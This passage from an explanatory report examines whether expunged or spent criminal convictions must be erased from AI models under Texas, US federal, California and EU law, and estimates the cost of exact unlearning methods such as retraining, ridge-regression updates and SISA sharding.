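| "compiles and disseminates for compensation" | Fits, if the company also sells records | Doubtful, since the developer sells a general service |
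| "criminal history record information" | Fits the purchased files, but hardly the weights | Does not fit, because Texas excludes published opinions and public court records |
| "in the possession of the entity" | Fits | Fits, if the weights contain the information at all |
| "has received notice" | Only once someone sends notice | Only once someone sends notice |
| "destroy" | Delete the person's row from the files | Never comes into play |

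The exclusion for court records and opinions protects most AI developers. If case A had happened in Houston, the conviction would have reached the chatbot through an appeals court's opinion, so the duty to destroy would not apply to it. The duty would not cover the risk score either, because Texas defines criminal history information as "identifiable descriptions and notations" of arrests, charges and their outcomes, collected by a criminal justice agency, and a conviction that changed one weight by 0.00013 left nothing identifiable in the model.

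The difficult case is a background-check company that trains a language model on its purchased files, perhaps to draft reports. If the company can type in a person's name and get back the right offence and year, the person has a good argument that it still possesses the information, even if it has deleted the files. The company could argue that a model weight is not a "description" of anyone. But a compressed file isn't readable by eye either, and compressing a database would not satisfy a duty to destroy it.

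The company's best reply relies on section 411.084 of the same chapter, which restricts what recipients may do with information obtained from the state's Department of Public Safety. In one subsection, the legislature extended "information" to cover information in "any subsequent form or use", but it didn't repeat that phrase in the section on destruction. A court could infer that lawmakers meant "destroy" to apply only to the records themselves, or it could equally decide that the phrase spells out what "information" already meant. The question appears to be untested.

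If weights do count, filtering the model's answers would not be enough. A filter satisfies "may not disseminate", but "destroy" must require something more. However, the damages clause lets the person recover damages, court costs and attorney's fees from a company that disseminates the information in violation of the section, and it doesn't mention a failure to destroy. A company with a reliable filter could therefore keep the weights and owe the person nothing under that clause.

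Section 411.084 may be the greater legal risk to a company that trains on data from the Department of Public Safety, because it allows only authorised uses of the data, whether or not a court has expunged the records. Knowingly using the data for an unauthorised purpose is a misdemeanour, and doing so for payment is a second-degree felony.

Other Texas laws restrict what companies may do with these records but do not require their destruction. Sellers of criminal records may not "compile or disseminate" a record once they have notice of the order, according to FindLaw's 2024 copy of section 552.1425, and a court may only warn a first-time violator. Businesses may not publish a record once they know of the order, according to Texas Public Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 109.005*. An output filter would satisfy the ban on publishing.

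### Background checks and the duty of accuracy

Federal law regulates the accuracy of what the same companies report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers consumer reporting agencies, which assemble information about people and sell it for decisions on credit, jobs and housing. Section 607(b), which JD Supra quotes, requires them to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" about the person. A company that followed reasonable procedures and still got a record wrong has not necessarily broken this rule.

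*The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey with two private background checks on each person, one from a service regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act and one from an unregulated service. On the regulated checks, 60% of the people had at least one false positive (an entry the state record did not support) and 90% had at least one false negative (an entry missing from the check). On the unregulated checks, the figures were 50% and 92%.

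The sample is small and comes from one state. The percentages count people with at least one error, so they don't show that most entries were wrong. Still, the regulated check did no better on false positives than the unregulated one, which casts some doubt on whether the accuracy duty works. A risk score trained on files like these is trained on errors even before a court seals any records.

An expunged conviction is less obviously a mistake, since courts treat a report of one as true in defamation cases. But federal courts have often found a technically true entry inaccurate under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it is misleading enough, and a background report that lists an expunged conviction gives an employer the impression that the conviction is still on the public record. In *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view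 that a company that reports public records violates section 607(b) if it lacks procedures to keep out expunged and sealed ones.

The bureau withdrew that opinion on 12 May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The bureau did not dispute its earlier reasoning. It acted mainly because its current policy is not to issue guidance, according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

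The statute has not changed. According to NCLC, Diane Thompson of the Center argued that companies still face private lawsuits and that lawyers can cite the old guidance for its reasoning. That is correct, but a judge may find the reasoning unpersuasive. Private suits are plentiful, and federal consumer-protection cases reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

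On the same day, the bureau withdrew a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and its 2022 interpretation that the Act overrides state law only to a limited extent. The second withdrawal could matter in Texas, where a background-check company might argue that federal law overrides the state duty to destroy records.

None of this creates much pressure to change a trained model. The accuracy duty applies to what a company reports, so a company can check each report against current court records without changing its model's weights. That check would prevent most of the harm to the people concerned because, as NCLC points out, the reporting of sealed records is what causes them to lose jobs and housing. A general chatbot probably falls outside the Act unless its developer sells it for decisions such as hiring or choosing tenants.

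### California's deletion right

California's general right to deletion helps very little with court records. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets a person ask a business to delete personal information that it collected *from* that person, but a developer who downloaded an opinion collected the information from a court or an archive.

The Act also excludes publicly available information, which includes anything lawfully made available from federal, state or local government records. The conviction in case A was public when the developer copied the opinion. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies after a court seals the file. The person can argue that the government no longer makes the record available, and the developer can argue that the government lawfully did so at the time of copying. Under European law, by contrast, personal data generally stay protected even after publication.

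In 2024 California passed Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the California Consumer Privacy Act and took effect in January 2025. It provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. This largely settles in California whether a model can legally hold personal information, a question that Texas leaves open. But the amendment deals with the format of the information and not its source, so a public court record that falls outside the Act is still outside it when a model's weights encode the record.

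### Orders to delete whole models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its children's app had collected without proper parental consent.

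The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices and breaches of particular statutes, such as the children's privacy law in the WW case. Developers usually obtain court data without such violations. A developer who downloads a public opinion deceives nobody, and a later sealing order doesn't make the download wrongful. It would be different if a company broke a licence to obtain records, or promised to purge expunged cases and then trained on them.

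Lawful collection may not be a complete defence either. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and the complaint was largely about the harm the system did in use. A company might face a similar case if its model kept including sealed convictions in its answers to landlords after repeated complaints. All three companies settled, however, so no court decided how far the FTC's power extends. Deleting a model is also a severe penalty for one stale record, because the company has to pay to train another.

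### Whether the duty should follow private copies

Ravid's *The Right to Social Expungement* describes a woman, M, whose boyfriend trafficked her when she was a teenager and who was convicted of prostitution. A court expunged the conviction, but a local newspaper's 2017 story stayed online. Two successive landlords found it and asked her to pay the rent in sex. The newspaper refused to take the story down.

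Ravid proposes a right to make newspapers remove stories about an offence that has since become legal, or about a case that a court has expunged or vacated. Ravid bases part of the argument on the amelioration doctrine in criminal law, under which a more lenient rule can benefit people who offended under the old one. Ravid reasons that if society has decided to end a punishment, it should not let search engines prolong it.

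In *Chasing a Clean Slate*, Lageson and Corda (2024) treat criminal records as personal data and clearance laws as a way for people to regain some control over who uses them. They argue that lawmakers have not kept up with the technology and should broaden these laws. This approach improves on the argument that failed in G.D.'s case because it doesn't require anyone to pretend that the conviction never happened. Medical records are true too, and the law still restricts who may pass them on. But the comparison is imperfect, because a patient tells a doctor things in confidence, while a guilty plea takes place in open court.

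The free-speech objection is that a legislature can order its own agencies, but not everyone else, to keep quiet. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is It Libel to Say Someone Was Convicted of a Crime* (2009) defended the lower court's ruling against G.D. on this ground, and Reporters Committee's *Martin v. Hearst* summarises a brief to similar effect. Goldman adds a practical worry that people who lose access to reports of dropped cases also lose a way to monitor the government. This seems right, because a reporter investigating whether a police force arrests people without good cause needs the records of arrests that didn't lead to convictions, which statutes like Connecticut's erase.

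The objection is strongest against Ravid's proposal, which is aimed at newspapers, and weaker against companies that sell reports on private individuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld damages over a false credit report sent to five subscribers, and the lead opinion gave such reports less protection than speech on public matters. Because that report was false and a report of an expunged conviction would be true, a company sued under the Texas statute would still have an argument.

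A chatbot falls between a newspaper and a background-check company, since the same model can explain a famous appeal to a student and look up a job applicant for an employer. A law that made a developer discard a whole model over one sealed misdemeanour would suppress a great deal of lawful speech to protect one person, and would almost certainly fail the narrow-rule test. A law against linking a private person's name to an expunged offence would be more likely to survive, particularly if it did not cover the opinion's legal reasoning and made exceptions for candidates and officials. But it would still restrict true statements, and after *G.D.* a court might well strike it down.

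## Erasure rights in Europe when the record is inside a model

In the European Union, a conviction is still personal data after a court announces it and a newspaper prints it. A developer therefore cannot rely on the argument that the record was public when the developer copied the opinion, which works in much of the United States.

The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights against a controller, the body that decides why and how to process their personal data. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, with exceptions, but does not mention AI models. Whether someone can have a conviction removed from a model depends largely on whether the weights count as personal data. If they do, the person still needs a ground for erasure to which no exception applies, and a regulator then has to decide how much work to expect of the developer,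 and how soon.

To apply Case A to Europe, suppose the shoplifter lives in an EU country whose courts published the 2018 opinion with the full name, and the conviction becomes spent in 2026, meaning national law lets the person treat it as over. Many European courts remove names from judgments before publishing them, so in practice a local newspaper would be a more likely source of the name. The GDPR applies to the developer if it has an establishment in the EU or offers its chatbot to people there.

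### Courts, police and companies

The rules differ according to who holds the record.

| Holder | Erasure rule | Deadline | Can the data protection regulator step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer or background-check company | GDPR, Article 17 | One month, or three at most | Yes |
| Police, prosecutors and prisons | National law under Article 16 of the Law Enforcement Directive | "Without undue delay" | Yes, though a country may exempt prosecutors acting judicially |
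| A court deciding cases | The GDPR or the directive, depending on the case | As above | No |

The Law Enforcement Directive covers authorities that process data to investigate or prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. They must erase data when holding it breaks the directive's main rules or when another law requires erasure. If they need the data as evidence, they restrict its use instead. A Bulgarian case decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2024 involved a person who had been convicted of false testimony and later legally rehabilitated, and whose police record included biometric and genetic data. The Court held that a country may not let its police keep such data on everyone convicted of an intentional offence until they die, without regular reviews and a right to erasure once the police no longer need it. A police force with a risk score trained on its own files may therefore have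 to delete a rehabilitated person's row. Whether it must also refit the score depends on what the weights contain, as it does for a private company.

Regulators have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, because supervision could threaten judges' independence. The Court of Justice read this limit broadly in 2022, applying it to a Dutch court that had let journalists see documents from a case. A regulator therefore probably can't order the appeals court in case A to remove the name from its published opinion, or tell a judge to stop consulting a risk score. The person keeps their rights but has to exercise them through the court itself or whatever body the country has set up within the judiciary.

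A company that trains a commercial model on published judgments gets no such protection. It is harder to say whether a court that trains a model on its own files does. Training a model is different from deciding a case, but a regulator who could make a court rebuild the tool its judges rely on would have some influence over those judges.

### Are the weights personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator considers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Information that fails this test is anonymous, and the GDPR gives no right to have it erased.

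In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board answered that it is not, and that regulators should decide case by case. It said some models can never be anonymous because they are designed to provide personal data from their training, for example by answering questions about specific people. With any other model, personal data may still be "absorbed" in the weights, so the developer has to show that the chance of someone obtaining it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

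A legal language model sold as a way to look up a named person's court history would probably be in the category of models that can never be anonymous. The developer of a general chatbot would reply that it didn't design the model to answer questions about private individuals, and would then have to produce evidence that the model doesn't answer them.

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had taken the opposite view, arguing that language models store no personal data, so people's rights apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights reflect only that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. On this view, no fragment points to a person the way a vehicle identification number points to a car and its owner. Hamburg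 added that people are not reasonably likely to extract training data, because doing so takes expertise, may be illegal, and requires access to the original data to confirm the result.

The argument about fragments isn't convincing, because a text file also stores a name as characters that identify nobody on their own, and everyone accepts that the file contains personal data. The test should be whether the system can reassemble the name and connect it to the right offence. Hamburg's argument about effort is better, and probably correct for most people who appear in court records. But an attack may be unnecessary for a name that the training data repeat often. Pesch (2025) points out in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that users can get training data out of chatbots with prompts as simple as "Who is…".

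Pesch, a German law professor, wrote this for a consultation by the BfDI, Germany's federal data protection regulator. Pesch also reports, citing two sources, that Hamburg's regulator expressly gave up its position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. In *AI and GDPR* (2025), France's regulator, the CNIL, accepts that a large language model may contain personal data.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that means depends on the application. The same weights might then hold personal data in a public chatbot but not in a feature that only transcribes voice messages. This reading fits the GDPR's wording well, but the answer is unstable, because a model could start to hold personal data when someone builds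 a new product on it.

### What the copyright cases add

Two copyright rulings from November 2025 deal with a similar question, whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was an act of reproduction, and so was giving them to a user. GEMA had obtained the lyrics just by asking for the words of each song, and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* adds that GEMA did not have to locate the lyrics in the weights.

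A week earlier, the English High Court had ruled on a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* compares the two cases. The English judge held that the weights were not an infringing copy, because training had changed them without storing Getty's pictures in them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judge in a US case against Meta did not analyse whether weights are copies, and considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for books.

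The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced a particular text, while Getty's claim did not depend on showing that the model stored any picture. Both results fit the EDPB's approach of examining each model individually.

Neither ruling settles case A, because copyright protects wording and the GDPR protects facts about people. A model can retain the fact without the wording, so a ruling like Getty's would not help the developer much. But the Munich court's reasoning is also harder to apply, because a whole song is too long for a model to guess, while it might attribute a common offence like shoplifting to anybody. The shoplifter would have a much stronger case if the model also gave the right year and town.

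A model's output about an identifiable person can be personal data even if it is false, according to the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024). However, the developer is not responsible if the model draws only on what the user typed. For example, someone who pastes an old news story into a chatbot and asks for a summary is responsible for that use of the data.

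Most risk scores should count as anonymous, because nobody can recover a man's record from a weight that it moved by 0.00013. A score is less safe when it covers a rare offence with only three past defendants. If it gives the next such defendant a 67% risk, two of the three were rearrested, and someone who knows what happened to two of them can work out the third. The CNIL gives support vector machines as another exception. These are an older type of model that can keep some training rows as part of its parameters. Researchers have used them to predict judgments, and a developer can find and remove a person's row from such a model.

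### Grounds for erasure

Article 17 lists six grounds. Two of them depend on consent, which the shoplifter never gave, but the others could help.

Unlawful processing is the most far-reaching ground for erasure, because of Article 10 of the GDPR. A private body may process data about criminal convictions only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", meaning that they need the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. For convictions, they must also satisfy Article 10. National laws authorise some uses, for example by certain employers, but a developer that collected convictions along with the rest of the web would struggle to find a law that covers it.

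Read literally, Article 10 would make the training of almost every general language model unlawful. The Court of Justice faced the same problem with search engines in *GC and Others* (2019). It held that the restriction on conviction data applied to a search engine, but only once somebody asked it to remove a link. AI developers would like the same treatment, but they have a weaker claim to it because a search engine links to pages that other people control, while a developer copies the pages and trains on them. The difference may not matter much in case A, because the shoplifter has made a request and the developer now needs a legal reason to continue either way.

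The right to object may be easier to use, because the person doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. If a developer relies on legitimate interest to process someone's data, that person can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer then has to show compelling grounds to continue. The CNIL gives the example of things a person wrote online as a minor, and a spent conviction seems at least as good a reason. The developer's best reply is that lawyers need the opinion's point about intent at a self-service till, but they can understand that point without the name. The shoplifter can therefore also argue that the name is no longer necessary for the developer's purpose. Some countries may also require private holders to delete spent convictions, which would be another ground for erasure.

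### Old convictions and freedom of expression

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) lists five exceptions that allow a controller to refuse erasure: freedom of expression, legal duties and official tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. A developer might argue that training a model is research, but the research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and removing one name from billions of documents would do neither.

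Freedom of expression is a more serious objection. The leading case on old convictions is *Hurbain v. Belgium*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2023. In 1994 the newspaper *Le Soir* named a driver who had caused a fatal road accident. A court convicted him in 2000, and he obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online, where a search for his name brought up the story. He was a doctor and worried that his patients would find it. Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with the letter X in the online version.

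Hurbain argued that the order violated press freedom, and the Grand Chamber rejected the claim by twelve votes to five. The judges weighed the kind of information involved, how much time had passed and whether the story was still of current interest. They also considered how well known the person was and how he had behaved since the events, the harm to him, how easily people could find the story, and the burden on the press. The newspaper kept its original print archive, so the order did not alter the historical record.

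Belgium was free to make this order, but the ruling does not require every country to make one. In 2018 the same Court had upheld Germany's refusal to make media companies remove the names of two men convicted of murdering a famous actor. National courts therefore have wide discretion to order or refuse the removal of names, and the seriousness of the crime and public interest in it matter a great deal.

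Nearly all of the *Hurbain* factors favour the shoplifter, because the offence was minor, nine years have passed, and the person is not a public figure. An AI developer also has a weaker claim to press freedom than a newspaper, and nobody relies on a model's weights as the historical record. However, an editor can replace a name with X in an article, while nobody can do so directly in the weights. The developer can replace the name in its training files and leave the opinion's legal reasoning intact, but the change takes effect only when it next trains a model.

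*GC and Others* offers the bookkeeper in case B a different possible remedy. A search engine that keeps links to an earlier stage of criminal proceedings must at least arrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with links to that information first. If courts applied the same rule to a chatbot, an answer that mentions the fraud conviction would have to begin with the reversal.

### What the developer must do

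The developer must first find the person's data. Under Article 11, a controller that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to collect more information just to answer requests. Where possible, it must tell the person that it can't identify them, and the person can then supply the missing details. The shoplifter could send the name, the town and the case number. The CNIL recommends that the developer then question the model with a prepared list of prompts to see what it has retained. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, the developer should tell the person that the model may still have memorised their data.

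If the model holds the data, the CNIL wants the developer to consider retraining whenever this is not disproportionate. Proportionality depends mostly on how sensitive the data are and what would happen if the model disclosed them, balanced against the developer's freedom to run a business. Developers can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. They normally have one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous, as long as they tell the person who made the request.

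A company that refits a risk score every three months can just about meet this timetable, even for someone who requests erasure the day after a refit. With a yearly refit, the same person could wait nine months past the deadline. The developer of a large language model is in a worse position, because it may never retrain an old model from scratch.

The CNIL softened its position in February 2025. It accepted that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request, and that it may allow flexible timelines where the developer must comply. The GDPR allows no extension beyond three months, so this flexibility is best understood as a statement about enforcement, which a court would not have to follow. The CNIL also urges developers to find ways to prevent models from disclosing personal data. An output filter, which blocks certain answers before the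 user sees them, is the obvious choice where retraining would be disproportionate.

Pesch also thinks filters could sometimes be an adequate answer to an individual erasure request, because removing one person's data from a model can make other people's data easier to extract. But a filter only helps while the developer controls access to the model. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter.

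Article 19 of the GDPR also requires the developer to tell every recipient of the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that has published its weights usually doesn't know who downloaded them. The CNIL suggests logging downloads and requiring users by contract to switch to updated versions, much as the Courtsdesk agreement extended to products made from the data. This works for a company with customers but does little about anonymous downloads.

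A company that builds on another developer's model has duties of its own. According to the EDPB, if the model retains personal data, the company should check whether the developer processed that data unlawfully, for instance by looking for a regulator's or court's finding against the developer. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the use of the model itself. A developer facing many requests about convictions therefore has a reason to remove all such data instead of handling one name at a time.

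### The case against retraining for one person

Many companies delete the person's source data, keep it out of future training, and leave existing models unchanged. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends this practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit a record's exclusion from future training, but that methods for removing a record from a finished model aren't yet reliable or verifiable enough to count as compliance. Retraining would do little for the person's privacy, because one individual's influence is spread across billions of weights.

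Kota says this holds only if the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests already show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, the company should consider a planned retraining. No regulator has yet tested the position in an enforcement case.

The argument against immediate retraining is right for an ordinary person in an ordinary dataset. If one row barely changes a risk score's estimates, refitting the score immediately would waste money. The argument is much weaker for the shoplifter, because Article 10 puts the lawfulness of the training in doubt and a model that answers "convicted of shoplifting in 2017" has failed the memorisation test. The record's influence is also not much diluted if the training data held many copies of the opinion. A regulator might still accept a filter until the next planned retraining,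 because the conviction was for a minor offence and retraining could be very expensive. The shoplifter would have a stronger case for faster action if the model were used to screen tenants.

The evidence in such a dispute will come mostly from the developer, since outsiders rarely have the training data or full access to the model. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. Pesch argues that regulators should hold developers to this and demand real studies, and criticises the Cologne court for relying on unsubstantiated assumptions when it weighed the interests in the Meta case. That demand seems fair, and a developer that wants to rely on Kota's argument should have to show the tests that support it.

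### How companies handle erasure now

Regulators have been checking how well organisations handle ordinary erasure requests, which are much easier than requests about a model. In a joint review in 2025, 32 authorities received answers from 764 controllers. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", according to the EDPB. Seventeen authorities found controllers whose procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or outdated. Some controllers used poor anonymisation techniques instead of deleting data, and many left backups out without giving a reason.

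The situation is probably worse than the questionnaire responses show. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, but answering was voluntary in many countries, so organisations with something to hide could ignore the questionnaire. However, the authorities that took enforcement action found that most of the controllers' refusals were justified.

A backup, unlike a model, contains a row that someone can find and delete, so an organisation that hasn't worked out how to erase records from its backups is unlikely to have a plan for its models. It may also feel little pressure to make one. Most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. People with spent convictions would have to know that a model holds their record before they could ask for its erasure.

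### The proposed amendments

The law may change in developers' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would narrow the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data (data with the names replaced by codes) would not be personal for a holder with no means of re-identifying anyone. It would also let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

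Legance (2026), an Italian law firm, explains that under the new definition the same dataset could be personal data for one company and not for another. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor opposed the change in February 2026. The change could have meant that a developer with the training files held personal data while a customer running the same model did not. It would have made little difference to the shoplifter, because a chatbot that prints a full name has not pseudonymised it.

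The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They also kept legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, together with the right to object. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) calls this legal basis shaky and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

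Campaigners object most strongly to the new article on AI, which noyb's *AI* (2026) calls a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group, led by the privacy activist Max Schrems, argues that the article would treat companies' interests as overriding by default, and that the safeguards it mentions already exist. Such a default would make it harder to show that a developer had trained unlawfully on ordinary personal data. Convictions should be better protected, because developers must separately satisfy Article 10, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough for that. The shoplifter could still object, although a developer would probably cite the new article as evidence that its interests are compelling.

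None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree a position before it can negotiate with the member states, and Rudl reported in October that it expected to agree one in February. A split within the EPP, the Parliament's largest group, has since paused the talks there, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business lobby.

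## Retraining without the record, and what it costs

Developers who refuse to retrain a model for one person usually say it would cost too much. That is untrue of a risk score, which costs very little to retrain. For a large general model, the computing alone can cost more than $100 million, and under the CNIL's proportionality test a regulator is very unlikely to demand that over one shoplifting conviction.

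### What exact unlearning guarantees

The simplest way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from the training files, train a new model on the rest, and replace every copy of the old model. Researchers call any method with the same result "exact unlearning".

"The same result" needs a definition, because training involves chance. The computer usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on identical files produce two different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is:

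P[U(A(D), F) = m] = P[A(D \ F) = m], for every possible model m

Here A is the training procedure, D is the full training set, F is the forget set, D \ F is the retain set, and U is whatever the developer does to remove F. The condition holds if removing the record produces each possible model with exactly the same probability as training without it. Retraining from scratch on D \ F meets the condition because a record that isn't in the training data can't affect the weights.

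This guarantee covers only the record, while the shoplifter in case A cares whether the model can reveal the conviction at all. The new model can still learn about the conviction from any later opinion or news story left in the retain set. Even if a search found and removed all of these, the model could still guess. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a model retrained without any data about a particular person. When a user enters the person's address and some demographic details, the model correctly infers their health status from what it learned about similar people. A model could guess at a criminal record in the same way.

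Retraining a model without a case should not make it get that case wrong. Achille, Kearns and colleagues point out in *AI model disgorgement* (2024) that a model that has forgotten a photograph of a dog should still recognise the dog. Similarly, a judgment predictor retrained without a sealed shoplifting case should probably still predict a conviction on those facts, because the other shoplifting cases support that prediction.

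Replacing every copy of the old model is the step developers are most likely to get wrong. Even after they replace the model that customers use, the record may remain in backups, checkpoints (saved states of a partly trained model) and smaller models trained on the old model's answers.

### The cost for three kinds of model

A laptop can fit a logistic regression to 50,000 defendants in seconds. Some simple models don't even need a refit. In ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum while keeping the weights small, the formula for the weights is:

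w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the table of inputs with one row per defendant, y is the list of outcomes, λ is a constant and I is the identity matrix. Each defendant adds one term to XᵀX and one to Xᵀy. The company can subtract an expunged defendant's two terms, solve the equation again, and get exactly the weights a full refit would give. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) does something similar for a specially built kind of neural network, and the result remains exact after any series of deletions. A court that relies on a risk score may want to test the new version before using it, and that would take much longer than the arithmetic.

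Developers build many judgment predictors by fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on a narrower collection, such as one state's judgments. To remove a record in that collection, the developer goes back to the general model and repeats the fine-tuning without it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) timed this on small collections. Training a model with 2.8 billion weights on about 20,000 short passages took 53 minutes on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. Repeating the run without 5% of the passages took 52 minutes. At that rate, a collection fifty times as large would take about 44 hours on the same chip.

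Renting the newer H100 chip cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so even 44 hours would cost only about $120. But this retraining removes the record only from the company's own training. If the general model had already learned the shoplifter's name from a public archive, the company would be repeating its training on a model that still contained the name.

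The general model is a different matter. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes, and many of the models used considerably less. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they manage 40% of that speed:

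10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2.74 ≈ $190 million

At the median advertised price of $3.53, the total is about $245 million. Newer chips wouldn't obviously reduce it. The B200 rented for an implied $9.52 an hour in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026), so it would have to be more than about 2.7 times as fast as an H100 to cost less. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days, nearly all of the month that the GDPR allows for an ordinary erasure request.

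| Model | Time to retrain | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, 50,000 defendants | Seconds on a laptop | Under a cent |
| Fine-tuned legal model | An hour to a few days on one GPU | A few dollars to a few hundred |
| General model, 10²⁶ operations | 69 million chip-hours | $190 million to $245 million |

These figures leave out staff, failed runs and safety testing. A model a tenth of the size would cost a tenth as much, and the largest models probably cost more. An FTC order to delete such a model would also cost the developer roughly this total in new computing.

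A retrained neural network can also behave quite differently from the old one even if the training data barely changed, and Achille and colleagues warn that frequent retraining would disrupt the products other companies have built on it. Logistic regression mostly avoids this problem because there is normally a single best fit to the data, so only the row's removal changes the result.

### Splitting the data into shards

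Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which gives the same guarantee with less computation. The developer splits the training data into parts, called shards, and trains a model separately on each. The system then combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging. Each record affects only one model, so when a court expunges a case, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer can also add each shard's data in slices and save a checkpoint before each one, so that retraining can start from the checkpoint before the slice containing the deleted record. For a single deletion, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average.

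The savings shrink quickly as deletions accumulate. One random deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected share of the data that the developer must train on again is therefore:

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

| Random deletions (K), with 20 shards | Expected share retrained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
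| 100 | 99% |

The developer also saves the work of training on the K deleted records, but that is a tiny amount. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping at about three deletions per shard, which is the row for 60.

The formula assumes that each deletion is one record in one shard. The opinion in case A appeared in the training data twelve times, in slightly different versions. If a developer scattered those copies at random over 20 shards, removing this one opinion would mean retraining about 46% of the data. Sharding therefore works for court opinions only if the developer first finds all the copies and puts them in the same shard.

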